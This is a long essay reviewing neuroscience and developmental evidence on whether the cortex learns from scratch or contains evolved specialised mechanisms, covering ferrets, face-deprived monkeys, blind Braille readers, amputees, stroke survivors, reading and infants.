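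The ferrets' choices between left and right show that they grouped the light with other lights, but cannot establish Mind Hacks' conclusion that they experienced it as visual. They had lived with the altered pathway since birth, so the rest of the brain had plenty of time to learn what signals from this area meant.

The ferrets could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones with the rewired pathway, though their vision was less sharp than normal. The input to the cortex may partly explain this. Sharma and colleagues note that most of the fibres reaching the rewired cortex come from a class of retinal cells called W cells, whereas the visual cortex receives its input from two other classes, X and Y. W cells generally carry less spatial detail, so vision through them would probably be less sharp however well the cortex learned to use their signals.

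### Whether hearing and sight already share a plan

Makin and Krakauer dispute the usual conclusion from the ferret experiments, that an area of cortex can take on almost any function. They say that an area has reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and so supports new behaviour. The ferrets clearly meet the first condition. But detecting a light does not require cells that are selective for angle, so the behavioural test did not show that the animals used the new map. Telling fine stripes from coarse ones is more demanding, but does not require sensing their angle either.

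Makin and Krakauer also argue that the auditory and visual cortex were alike to begin with. Both amplify signals from the thalamus, much as Douglas and Martin's canonical circuit does. The auditory cortex may therefore have applied its usual operations to visual signals. Sur's team had likewise proposed that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Makin and Krakauer leave open whether the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure, could do as well if a surgeon sent visual signals there.

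This objection weakens the idea that any area can do anything more than it weakens cortical uniformity. If one set of operations works for both light and sound, that supports Mountcastle's proposal, at least for sensory areas. The operations were also not entirely fixed in advance, because the connections within the rewired cortex came to resemble those of the visual cortex. The findings therefore count against the prediction that a rewired area will keep its original specialisation and handle its new input badly or not at all. They do not test most of the mechanisms that Tooby and Cosmides propose, such as those for recognising kin or cheaters, because nobody expects to find these in a primary sensory area.

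The experiments are also consistent with Zhu's comparison with stem cells, since visual input might have switched on a dormant program for vision in the auditory cortex. The map may be crude because such a program ran in the wrong place, or because a general learning rule had poor input and unsuitable starting connections. Distinguishing these explanations would require an input for which evolution could not have prepared a program, such as written text for humans.

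### Monkeys that grew up without seeing faces

Experiments that restrict an animal's experience avoid the problem of artificial wiring, because the brain develops with its normal connections while the experimenter removes one kind of thing from the animal's environment.

Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When he tested them with photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces to other objects and could tell individuals of both species apart. He then let them see either human or monkey faces for a month. Soon afterwards they could distinguish faces of the species they had seen, but had marked difficulty with the other. *Face processing in animal models*, a review of research on newborn animals, takes this as evidence for an innate but coarse representation of faces that experience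 makes more specific.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques similarly and also scanned their brains. The carers wore welders' masks and played with the monkeys several times a day. The monkeys had toys and moving, fur-covered substitute mothers, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. They remained lively and curious, so general neglect probably doesn't explain the scan results.

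Four normally raised monkeys had four or five face patches each, in the usual places. The three deprived monkeys showed only a weak, inconsistent preference for faces over objects, or none. The same part of their cortex did respond to faces, but less than to hands or other objects. The rest of their visual system looked normal, with areas for bodies and scenes in roughly the usual positions and maps of the visual scene that matched those of other monkeys. They also had strong hand areas, which averaged 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in the normally raised animals. Hands were probably the most interesting body part these monkeys had seen.

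Both results could be true of the same brain, because Sugita measured where monkeys looked and the scans measured what their cortex had become selective for. Circuits below the cortex, such as those in the superior colliculus, might turn a young monkey's eyes towards movement and small areas of high contrast. In an ordinary upbringing, these circuits would often bring faces to the centre of gaze, and face patches would develop in the part of the cortex that represents it, as Arcaro and Livingstone propose. A monkey that never saw a face would still have these circuits, but its cortex would have no faces to learn from. It might therefore look readily at its first photograph of a face without having a face patch.

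This explanation is limited, because the two studies also disagree about what face-deprived monkeys prefer to look at. Arcaro and colleagues tracked where the monkeys looked in 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands. Every normally raised monkey looked more at the faces, and every deprived monkey looked more at the hands. The researchers conclude that even the interest in faces comes from experience, since faces accompany food, play and comfort in a normal infancy. They add that Sugita's own statistics showed no significant preference for faces in the deprived animals and no significant ability to tell faces apart.

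The average did lean towards faces, and a non-significant result in a small group does not show that the preference was absent. Sugita also compared faces with objects, while the later study compared them with hands, which had fed and handled the monkeys all their lives. A monkey could prefer a face to an object and still prefer a hand to a face. The subcortical explanation therefore remains plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the claim about the cortex, and neither study recorded from the circuits it relies on. Margaret Livingstone, who led the later study, accepts that circuits below the cortex may drive early looking at faces, but rejects the idea that they contain a template of a face.

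Critics of the scanning study have suggested that the monkeys were born with a face area that deteriorated from disuse. Such losses do occur, as in a classic experiment that Makin and Krakauer describe. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months. Many cells in a normal cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes, but in these kittens nearly all responded only to the eye that had stayed open.

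The withering account is hard to reconcile, however, with the late appearance of face patches in normal monkeys. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports repeated scans in which even infants that lived with their mothers and saw faces constantly developed the patches only gradually. For the account to be right, the patches would have to be present but undetectable at birth even in healthy animals, then disappear in deprived ones before they could be detected. Arcaro and colleagues call this version of the innate view essentially unfalsifiable, which is a little too strong, since electrodes might yet find face-selective cells in the cortex of a newborn monkey that had never seen a face.

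The effects of the deprivation lasted for years. Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, tested three such monkeys two, three and five years after they began to see faces. The monkey with five years' experience no longer preferred to look at hands, but the other two still did. In all three, cells in the relevant part of the cortex responded to a mixture of faces and hands, and did not reliably distinguish between individuals or between threatening and neutral expressions. In a later analysis, Sharma et al. put more weight on recovery, finding that deprived monkeys do acquire some selectivity for faces even though the deficits persist. The cortex can evidently keep learning about faces after infancy, but it learns less well once it has organised itself around something else. A general learner with a sensitive period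 would behave this way, but a specialised one might too.

These findings count against an innate face area in the cortex, and so against the part of Zador's scaffold that he places there. They fit Byrnes's claim that any innate preference for faces must come from below the cortex. They are weaker evidence about how general the cortical learner is, because faces, hands, bodies and scenes are all visual.

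### Which events an animal can connect

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists assumed that an animal could learn to connect almost any cue it noticed with almost any consequence. John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested this in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966). They gave thirsty rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash of light and a click at every lick. They then made some rats ill with X-rays or a mild poison, and gave others electric shocks to the feet. Afterwards, they presented the flavour separately from the light and click.

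| What followed drinking | Later response to flavoured water | Later response to plain water with light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Illness** | Rats avoided it | Rats went on drinking |
| **Electric shock** | Rats went on drinking | Rats avoided it |

The comparison shows that learning depended on which cue went with which consequence. The rats that became ill did not learn about the light and noise, but the shocked rats did, so the cues were not too hard to notice. Illness was also a strong enough punishment, because it put rats off the taste.

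Rats' tendency to link illness with taste is probably not learned from the many meals they eat, because one-day-old pups already show it. In a 1982 study by Glenda Gemberling and Michael Domjan, poison made pups of that age avoid a taste but not a texture, and shock made them avoid a texture but not a taste. The bias also suits the way a species feeds. Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and quail sour blue water and then made them ill. The rats later avoided sour water, while the quail, which find food by sight, avoided blue water more strongly than sour water.

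Rats can also learn a taste aversion even when illness follows the taste by several hours, whereas they seldom connect a sound with a shock that comes more than a minute or so later. This makes sense because poisonous food takes time to make an animal ill, and Cosmides and Tooby accordingly treat food aversion as a separate learning mechanism.

Taste aversion may be less separate from other kinds of learning than it seems. It shows blocking, as does learning about lights and sounds that predict food. The same general rule could therefore produce both, with memory lasting much longer for tastes than for sounds. Wiring might explain part of the selectivity. Signals from the tongue and the gut meet in the parabrachial nucleus, a small area of the brainstem, and damage there can stop rats from learning taste aversions. If a learning rule strengthens connections only where two signals meet, evolution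 can control what an animal learns by controlling which signals meet, without adding a new rule.

*Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (1989), by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka, reports a more specific bias. Monkeys raised in a laboratory often show little fear of snakes until they see another monkey react to one. Cook and Mineka filmed frightened monkeys and edited the film so that the same display of fear seemed to be a response to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, artificial flowers or a toy rabbit. After 12 viewing sessions, the monkeys shown the snake or crocodile films feared those objects, but the monkeys shown the flower or rabbit films had not learned to fear flowers or rabbits.

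In a later study, Cook and Mineka gave monkeys food for solving problems that used the filmed snakes and flowers as cues. The monkeys learned about equally fast with either, so the flowers were not simply harder to see or remember. The bias was therefore specific to fear, much as the rats' bias was specific to certain pairs of events. Experimenters have made a similar bias evolve in fruit flies.

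The monkeys' bias is harder to attribute to wiring between senses, because they see both snakes and flowers. Something in the monkey must distinguish a snake's shape from a flower's before fear learning begins, and it may be a crude detector below the cortex. Quan Van Le and colleagues reported in 2013 that some cells in the pulvinar of macaques responded more strongly and quickly to pictures of snakes than to faces, hands or simple shapes, though the monkeys had had no chance to meet a snake before the experiment. But the pulvinar also receives signals from the cortex, so the recordings do not show where the distinction arises. If it arose in cortex that had never learned about snakes, Tooby and Cosmides would be right to list "snake" among the mind's built-in concepts, and Byrnes would be wrong about at least that part of the cortex.

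### Behaviour that needs little or no learning

Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister described an innate visual reaction in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli* (2013). They put mice in an arena with a shelter and a screen overhead. The first time the mice saw a dark disc expand quickly on the screen, as the shadow of a diving bird would, they ran for the shelter or froze.

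The brainstem escape circuit, which starts in the superior colliculus and does not need the cortex, produces this reaction. The reaction is therefore compatible with the view that the cortex learns from scratch, though it would refute the claim that the whole brain does.

The reaction also depends partly on learning, because evolution supplies the alarm and the urge to hide but the mouse has to learn where it can hide. In experiments by Ruben Vale, Dominic Evans and Tiago Branco (2017), mice fled towards the remembered position of a shelter without needing to see it. They had learned the position from a single brief visit. When the experimenters moved the shelter, the mice at first ran to the old place. When there was no shelter, they tended to freeze.

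Newly hatched chicks similarly combine learning with built-in preferences. A chick soon becomes attached to whatever conspicuous moving object it sees, which is normally its mother but can be a coloured box. This learning, called imprinting, looks very open-ended, but Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues showed in 2005 that chicks with no visual experience already prefer moving dots that trace the joints of a walking animal to dots that move at random. They approached the dots of a walking cat as readily as those of a hen. Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found that chicks raised in darkness also come to prefer a stuffed hen to a jumbled version of one, and that the head and neck matter most.

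Horn and his colleagues damaged a small region of the forebrain in chicks, which separated this preference from what chicks learn. These chicks no longer preferred a box on which they had imprinted. They still preferred a hen, but could not learn to recognise a particular one. An innate attraction to hens in general apparently directs the chick towards its mother, and a different part of the brain learns what she looks like. Johnson and John Morton later proposed a similar two-part account of how human babies learn to recognise faces.

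These results rule out the "equipotential" mind that Tooby and Cosmides attack, which starts with no preferences and can connect anything with anything. They are compatible with a general learning rule that receives innate signals about what to watch, fear and avoid, and the mice and chicks show how such signals can guide learning without replacing it. But each innate signal needs its own mechanism, and supporters of general learning have to say where it is. They can point to a known circuit for the looming reaction. Horn's lesions show only that the chick's attraction to hens does not depend on the one region he damaged, so it could still reside in a part of the forebrain that Byrnes would expect to learn from scratch. If supporters could answer every such finding by assuming another undiscovered detector below the cortex, no experiment on innate behaviour would count against them.

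## Evidence from blindness, amputation, early brain injury and reading

Blindness, amputation and stroke change the input to parts of the human cortex, so they can provide evidence that researchers cannot get by rewiring children's brains as they did the ferrets'. Schools also teach children skills, such as reading, that their distant ancestors did not need.

### Braille and language in the visual cortex of blind people

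*Activation of the primary visual cortex by Braille reading in blind subjects* (Sadato, Pascual-Leone and Grafman, 1996) used PET scans to compare brain activity in sighted people and in Braille readers who lost their sight early in life. When participants had to tell patterns apart by touch, the primary visual cortex became more active in the blind readers and less active in the sighted people. Touch that required no judgement did not activate it in either group.

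An area can be active during a task without contributing to it, so in 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues tried disrupting the visual cortex. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disturbs the cortex beneath it with magnetic pulses. Blind readers made twice as many errors when the pulses were delivered over the visual cortex as when they were fired into the air. Some readers felt Braille dots that were not there or missed dots that were. Sadato (1998) notes that the errors occurred in people who became blind early in life but not in sighted people. A woman blind from birth also lost the ability to read Braille after strokes in the visual cortex on both sides, although her sense of touch seemed otherwise normal.

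The visual cortex's response to grammar is harder to explain than its response to braille. Reading braille requires fine spatial judgements, as vision does, so the visual cortex might be doing much the same work with a different sense. *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011) found that parts of the left visual cortex respond to spoken language in people born blind. The response was stronger for sentences than for lists of unconnected words, and weakest for strings of meaningless words, as it is in language areas of the frontal and temporal lobes. Later experiments found that the visual cortex of blind people also responds more to sentences with complicated grammar than to simpler sentences of the same kind.

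The age at which someone becomes blind affects how their visual cortex responds to language. In *A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex* (2011), Bedny and colleagues compared people born blind with people who lost their sight later. Part of the visual cortex became active in both groups as they prepared to answer a question, even when they had heard only speech played backwards. But in the people born blind, and not in those who lost their sight later, several left visual areas responded more to sentences than to backwards speech.

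Bedny and Rebecca Saxe at first suspected that spoken language reached the visual cortex through Braille. According to MIT News, they tested this idea by scanning blind children, including some who had not yet learned Braille. The children's visual cortex responded strongly to spoken language by age four, and the response was unrelated to how well they knew Braille.

If these areas process grammar, then tissue that evolved for vision can learn something very different, as a general learning algorithm would predict. *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals* shows how a simple rule could bring this about. The researchers simulated frontal, temporal and visual areas, copied the main connections between them from anatomy, and trained the network on words using Hebbian learning. Without visual input, the circuits for words spread into the network's visual areas.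 The learning rule contained nothing specific to language, but the spread depended on the inherited connections between areas.

It is unclear how much the visual cortex contributes to understanding speech. According to *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, early visual areas in people born blind respond to spoken words, but their activity carries little information about fine differences in meaning. In one experiment, stimulating the back of the head made blind people worse at producing a suitable verb for a noun, and most of their errors concerned meaning. This suggests that some part of the visual cortex helps with language, though the stimulation may also have affected more distant areas.

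### Makin and Krakauer's case against takeover

Bedny has proposed that human cortical areas are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning they can take on a wide range of unrelated functions. Makin and Krakauer deny that the cortex is pluripotent at any age. They think blindness strengthens inputs and abilities that the visual cortex already has in sighted people. For instance, an area that loses its main input may become easier to excite, so that weak signals from touch or hearing produce much more activity. A scan could then show a large change even though the area had formed no new connections and was doing nothing new.

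Makin and Krakauer also question the stimulation study. Disrupting the visual cortex interfered with Braille reading more than disrupting the touch area for the reading hand did. They find this implausible if the visual cortex had merely taken over some of the processing of touch. But a blind reader might use the touch area to feel the dots and the visual cortex to recognise the letters. Disrupting either stage could then cause errors, and the earlier stage need not be the easier one to disrupt. Makin and Krakauer themselves suggest that the readers' difficulty may not have been with touch at all.

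Their best evidence is that many areas keep their usual task and perform it with another sense. One area responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people, and in blind people it responds when they feel models of hands. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes similar cases, in which an area for visual motion responds to moving sounds and touches, and areas involved in seeing where things are help to locate sounds. Sighted adults can also use visual cortex for touch. In an experiment by Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues (2016), sighted adults spent nine months learning to read Braille by touch. Their visual reading area became active, and stimulating it made them read less accurately.

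Deaf cats provide a more direct test, because experimenters can switch off a small area of the brain by cooling it. Cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at locating lights at the edge of their view. Cooling an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds removed this advantage but left the deaf cats as good as hearing cats. In a second experiment, cooling another sound-locating area left deaf cats almost unable to locate lights on the opposite side. Cooling an area of visual cortex also abolished this ability, in both deaf and hearing cats, so the auditory area assisted the visual system but could not replace it. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no significant effect on vision.

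The results of cataract surgery are another argument against takeover. Some children blind from birth can see a little immediately after surgeons remove their dense cataracts, even at age 12. They also experience the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Makin and Krakauer reason that vision should not return so readily if other functions had taken over the visual cortex. However, some sight can return even if the cortex has changed considerably. People who had cataracts as infants often have lasting difficulty telling faces apart, even when doctors treated them within months of birth.

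The case for unmasking is weaker for language than for touch and hearing. A capacity to locate things could plausibly work on both lights and sounds, but no one has identified a visual operation that would also analyse sentences. Makin and Krakauer answer that experiments on complex tasks leave too many other explanations open. Bedny and colleagues had partly addressed this objection by using control tasks that were harder than the sentences, so greater effort alone cannot explain the stronger response to sentences. The sensitive period is also hard to explain by unmasking, because if everyone has the capacity, losing one's sight as an adult should reveal at least some of it.

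On the other hand, Anna Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small part of the primary visual cortex responds more to speech than to reversed speech even in sighted people. The pathway that carries language to this area is therefore probably not new in blind people. But the response could reflect feedback from language areas, perhaps to support mental images, and does not show that a sighted person's visual cortex can analyse grammar.

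Much of the dispute is about what counts as a new function. An area whose connections suit it to locating objects may learn to do so from whatever signals it receives. The hypothesis of learning from scratch allows for innate wiring of this kind, so the findings on blindness count mainly against the idea that areas of cortex are interchangeable.

Arcaro and Livingstone's account of where the face area develops depends on babies looking straight at faces, so it has difficulty explaining findings from people born blind. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* reports that touching faces activates the usual face area in these people. An innate face area would explain this. Another possible explanation is that the area's connections to other parts of the brain, such as those involved in social life, lead it to learn about faces from whichever sense is available.

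### The body map after amputation

The touch area of the cortex contains a map of the body in which the face lies next to the hand. Tim Pons and colleagues studied monkeys that had lost all sensation from one arm years earlier, and found that the arm's part of the map now responded to touches on the face. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* describes this as an invasion covering 10 to 14 millimetres of cortex. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* points out that the responses were considerably weaker than those in the face's own territory and might come from inputs that already existed.

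Some people with amputations feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand. *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination* reports that brushing the face with a cotton swab produced such sensations in 42.1% of participants who had lost an arm or hand. The paper interprets this as evidence of change in the cortex, but that inference is based on what participants felt, and a change elsewhere in the nervous system could produce the same feeling.

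Most brain-scan studies of this question have compared amputees with other people, so they cannot show what an amputee's map looked like before the amputation. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three adults twice before a planned amputation and several times afterwards, in one case up to five years later. During the scans, the participants moved individual fingers, pursed their lips and flexed their toes. After the operation, they tried to move the fingers of the phantom hand, which all three could still feel. These attempts also contracted muscles in the remaining part of the arm, which shows that the participants were not just imagining the movements.

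The maps of the hand and lips barely changed. The researchers trained a computer program on scans made before the amputation to recognise which finger a participant was moving, then applied it to later scans of phantom movements. At each participant's last scan, it was right 90%, 67% and 89% of the time, well above chance each time. Some tests found slightly less distinct patterns for the fingers, but activity for the lips did not spread into the hand area. The maps also resembled those of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

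Schone and colleagues, who include Makin, think that earlier experiments were misleading because monkeys cannot report a phantom hand or move it on request. Experimenters touched the remaining parts of the body and assigned each spot in the cortex to whichever part produced the strongest response. With no hand to touch, they could assign the hand's area to the face even if that area still represented the hand.

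Three people are enough to show that an adult's map of the hand can survive amputation, but too few to show that it always does. Schone and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers have seen remapping in children. In people born without arms, reaching with the feet activates the hand area of the motor cortex. The adult findings count against the popular belief that the brain quickly reassigns any idle tissue. They are much weaker evidence about how the map arose, because these adults had decades to learn about the hand before losing it and kept trying to use it afterwards.

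### Language after a stroke at birth

Most adults rely mainly on the left side of the brain to understand sentences, and a large stroke there often causes lasting language problems. Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, studied 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had had a similar stroke around the time of birth. Each stroke had damaged at least a third of the cortex supplied by the left middle cerebral artery, which includes the usual language areas. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy siblings.

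In a scanner, the participants heard statements such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the statement was true. For comparison, they also heard the statements played backwards and listened for a beep. The siblings used mainly the left frontal and temporal areas. In all but one of the people who had had strokes, the response was stronger on the right, in roughly the mirror image of the normal language areas. The exception had one of the two smallest injuries. After a larger stroke, the whole network tended to develop on the right, whether the stroke had affected the front or the back of the language areas.

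Their language was close to normal. Those who had had strokes judged 95% of the sentences correctly, compared with 97% for their siblings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also did as well as their siblings on passive sentences and on sentences with one clause embedded inside another. The only significant difference was on a very easy comprehension test, where they scored 98% and their siblings 99.7%. However, they had slightly poorer short-term memory and slower mental processing.

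The right side of the brain normally helps people recognise emotion in a speaker's voice, and the participants could still do this too. Sentences and vocal emotion both activated the right frontal and temporal cortex, but the activated areas overlapped surprisingly little. The two functions seem to have developed in neighbouring areas, as they might if one learning system divided its tissue between them.

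For most participants, losing the usual language areas did not cause a lasting loss of language. This is evidence against a version of modularity in which only one fixed piece of tissue can support language. But language developed in the right-hemisphere areas most like the lost ones, and Newport and colleagues conclude that only certain parts of the cortex can support it.

Makin and Krakauer go further and deny that the right side acquired a new function. It is also active during language in healthy people, though less strongly than the left, and the difference is smaller in young children. Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists*, describe the early preference for the left as a weak bias that an injury can reverse, though it grows stronger with age and eventually becomes fixed. Newport and colleagues use this to explain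 why babies recover so much better than adults. The two groups therefore largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether to call the result reorganisation.

Makin and Krakauer also warn that most babies who have strokes have some lifelong difficulty. Newport's team chose participants with few other medical problems, which makes the effect of the stroke clearer but excludes many of the people who do worst. Still, the shift does not seem harmful. *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children* reports that among four-year-olds with left-sided strokes, those whose connections had shifted further to the right had better language.

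A general learner could produce this pattern if the two sides of the brain start with similar wiring, since each could then learn language. A specialised language mechanism could also produce it if a copy evolved on each side. Signed languages use the same areas, so the areas' role in language does not come from hearing or control of the mouth. To choose between the explanations, researchers would need to know whether these areas contain anything specific to language before a child has learned any.

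### Where reading and Pokémon settle

In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal to study how the brain's reading area, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere, depends on literacy. Of these adults, 10 had never learned to read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. The better someone could read, the more strongly written words activated the area. Written words also activated it in people who had learned to read as adults. In good readers, the area responded slightly less to faces, which suggested that words and faces compete for space.

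Scans of fourteen children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight, after they had learned, showed a reading area in all of them at eight. At five, the same patch had not responded differently to letters than to faces or made-up letters, whereas a nearby face area already responded more strongly to faces. The patch's response to faces did not change between the two ages, so reading did not seem to displace an earlier specialisation in faces.

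The future reading area already had distinctive connections. In 11 of the children, the researchers traced the fibres linking each point in the region to the rest of the brain at age five. They then used these connections to predict each child's later responses to words, with a model trained on the other ten children. The predicted reading area lay an average of 1.3 millimetres from the real one. Predictions based on where other children's reading areas lay were significantly less accurate. Compared with the face area, the future reading area had stronger links to regions of the left temporal and frontal lobes, which include the main language areas. In *Cortical selectivity driven by connectivity*, Li, Osher and colleagues argue that this pattern of connections is innate.

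A general learner could use such wiring without any innate knowledge of writing. An area that receives detailed visual signals and is connected to language areas is well placed to learn to link letters to speech.

The video game Pokémon provided another test of how location depends on experience. Jesse Gomez, who had played it obsessively from about the age of six, realised that it was close to a controlled experiment, because players had to tell apart hundreds of similar characters on the same small screen held at about arm's length. If the inherited visual map determines where responses to a category develop, the characters should activate the part of the visual cortex that represents the centre of gaze. *Extensive childhood experience with Pokémon suggests eccentricity drives organization of visual cortex* (Gomez, Barnett and Grill-Spector, 2019) confirmed this prediction in adults who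 had played heavily as children.

The experiment had only 11 experienced players, two of whom, Gomez and Michael Barnett, were also authors, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers identify brain region activated by Pokémon characters* (2019). A region that responded to the characters appeared in the same fold of the cortex across players, but not in people who had not played. Cartoon versions of the characters also activated this region, so it was not responding just to the blocky images on the screen.

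The location does not show that position in the visual field is the only influence. Janini and Konkle (2019), in *A Pokémon-sized window into the human brain*, call the evidence indirect, since a direct test would mean raising two groups of children with the same objects at different sizes. They also cite monkeys that learned three sets of shapes, all seen in the same part of the visual field. The monkeys developed a separate patch for each set, in a consistent arrangement, so shape seems to matter too. Another complication is that a region that prefers limbs responds to the edges of the view, although it lies in cortex that researchers had thought favoured the centre (Daniel-Hertz, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *An Eccentricity Gradient Reversal across High-Level Visual Cortex*). Gomez also worked on that study.

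Age also affects what the cortex can learn, but the evidence is mixed. Janini and Konkle report that young monkeys trained to distinguish letters develop patches of cortex for them, while adult monkeys given the same training do not. Yet the adults in Dehaene's study developed a reading area when they learned to read. People may differ from monkeys, or the new readers may have had more practice and stronger links to language.

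### The argument from recent skills

Reading is part of a broader argument for general learning. People can also master mathematics, programming and chess, none of which affected the survival of our distant ancestors. Natural selection cannot have built a mechanism for each, so something more general must be responsible.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a version of this argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He first asked why people need so much less training data than AI models. He thought evolution was a good explanation for vision, hearing and movement, because these abilities have mattered for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager may learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is already so good. But if people also learn quickly and reliably in fields that did not exist until recently, an evolved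 prior is a less likely explanation. Sutskever concluded that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

Patel noted that models were already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding. But Sutskever's claim was about learning, and a model can outperform a person after training on far more data than anyone could read in a lifetime. The three examples are not equally useful, because spoken language is old enough for evolution to have shaped the brain for it, while advanced mathematics and programming are not.

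Dehaene and Laurent Cohen offered a different account of recent skills, called neuronal recycling, in which a cultural skill takes over circuits that evolved for something similar and inherits some of their limitations. For example, the visual system tends to treat an object and its mirror image as the same, which is useful for recognising a tiger from either side. Children learning to read have to overcome this tendency, and often confuse "b" with "d". Part of reading also seems to rely on abilities that other primates have. In 2012, Jonathan Grainger and colleagues taught baboons to distinguish dozens of English words from strings of letters that were not words, though the baboons did not know what the words meant.

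Mathematics may also build on older abilities. In 2016, Marie Amalric and Dehaene asked 15 professional mathematicians to judge statements about subjects such as topology and algebra. The task activated areas that also respond to simple numbers, with little activity in the language areas. Recycling explains programming less well. When Anna Ivanova and colleagues scanned people reading computer code in 2020, the main response came from a network that may itself be an evolved mechanism but is hardly specialised, since it becomes active during many kinds of difficult task.

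Recycling also points to a bias in the evidence. We tend to notice only the recent skills that people managed to invent, learn and pass on, and inventors adapted those skills to suit human brains. Mark Changizi and colleagues showed in 2006 that the shapes common in writing systems, such as "T" and "L" junctions, are also common in natural scenes. Our success with such skills therefore does not show that people could learn any skill equally well.

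Even so, recycling needs a learning process, because an old circuit for recognising objects has no innate knowledge of letters and must be adjusted before it can support reading. If that process can also produce regions for Pokémon characters and Braille, it must be general at least within the recognition of shapes. Dehaene's account differs from the most sweeping claims for general learning by adding inherited limits on which brain areas can take on each skill and how easily people can learn it. To distinguish his account from a general learner with innate wiring, its supporters would have to predict which skills will be hard to learn because no suitable circuit exists.

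Modular theorists can point out that children learn to speak without lessons but usually need years of instruction to read and do arithmetic, as we would expect if speech has a specialised mechanism and the other two do not. Practice accounts for some of the difference, since children hear speech for most of the day from birth. It may not account for all of it, because many children still find reading difficult after thousands of hours at school. Recent skills such as reading are therefore good evidence that human learning extends well beyond the problems humans evolved to solve, but weaker evidence that older skills such as speech depend only on the same general process.

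### Inherited deficits in one ability

If genes can impair one ability and leave the rest intact, that ability might have its own evolved mechanism. Face blindness, or prosopagnosia, is the best-known example. About 2% of people have lifelong, severe difficulty recognising faces without any known brain injury, and the condition often runs in families. In 2010, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues tested twins on their memory for faces. Scores correlated at 0.70 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins, which suggests that genes have a large influence. Memory for faces was only weakly related to memory for words or abstract art.

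The case of Edward, a man with lifelong face blindness, is particularly strong evidence for the modular interpretation. Bradley Duchaine and colleagues trained him to recognise "greebles", computer-generated objects that differ from one another subtly, much as faces do. He learned them as well as other people did. A general weakness in learning to tell similar objects apart would probably have impaired his performance with greebles too.

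But Edward may be unusual. In a 2018 review, Joanna Geskin and Marlene Behrmann found that, among people with lifelong face blindness for whom there was enough data to tell, about four in five also had trouble recognising other objects. A general learner could have such a problem if part of its visual cortex had poor connections or unsuitable settings. Face recognition would suffer most because it requires especially fine distinctions. A baby with a weaker innate tendency to look at faces might also get less practice with them. These explanations are harder to apply to someone like Edward, who had no difficulty with greebles.

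An early injury can also cause face blindness. In 2000, Martha Farah and colleagues described Adam, a boy who suffered brain damage at one day old. At 16, he still could not recognise faces, but he was considerably better at recognising objects. Farah's team inferred that the genome must already distinguish faces from other objects, since otherwise his remaining cortex should have learned to recognise both. Unlike the people in Newport's study, Adam had damage on both sides of the brain, so he had no intact mirror-image area to take over.

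About half the members of a London family, known as the KE family, had an inherited speech disorder across three generations, which researchers once described as a specific problem with grammar. Later tests found that the affected members also had difficulty controlling movements of the mouth and face, and scored lower on average on non-verbal tests than their unaffected relatives. In 2001, geneticists traced the disorder to a fault in a gene called FOXP2, which is active in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, the regions that Byrnes thinks learn from scratch. Many other animals have a version of FOXP2, and young zebra finches copy songs less accurately when researchers reduce the gene's activity in part of the striatum. The fault may therefore impair the learning of complex movement sequences, which speech depends on more than most human activities do.

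Dyslexia shows most clearly that an inherited deficit need not mean that a specialised mechanism has failed. It can seriously impair reading in people who are otherwise able, and in twin studies genes account for roughly half of the differences in reading difficulty. Evolution cannot have built a mechanism for reading, so the genes must affect something older that reading relies on heavily, such as the processing of speech sounds or the connections between visual and language areas. Face blindness could have a similar cause. A specialised mechanism is still more plausible for faces than for writing, because recognising individuals mattered to our ancestors, but the inheritance of face blindness alone cannot show whether such a mechanism exists.

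## Studies of newborns and infants

A newborn has had almost no chance to learn about the world outside the womb. If it already responds usefully to faces, numbers or solid objects, it probably has an evolved prior, meaning that its genes prepared it to respond that way. This inference gets weaker with every week of experience. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, or 1,100 hours.

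Babies have already learned something by the time they are a few hours old. In 1980, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave newborns a dummy connected to a tape player and found that they adjusted their sucking to hear their mother's voice instead of another woman's. DeCasper and Melanie Spence later asked pregnant women to read a story aloud every day for the last six weeks of pregnancy. Their newborns preferred that story to an unfamiliar one, a preference they could not have inherited.

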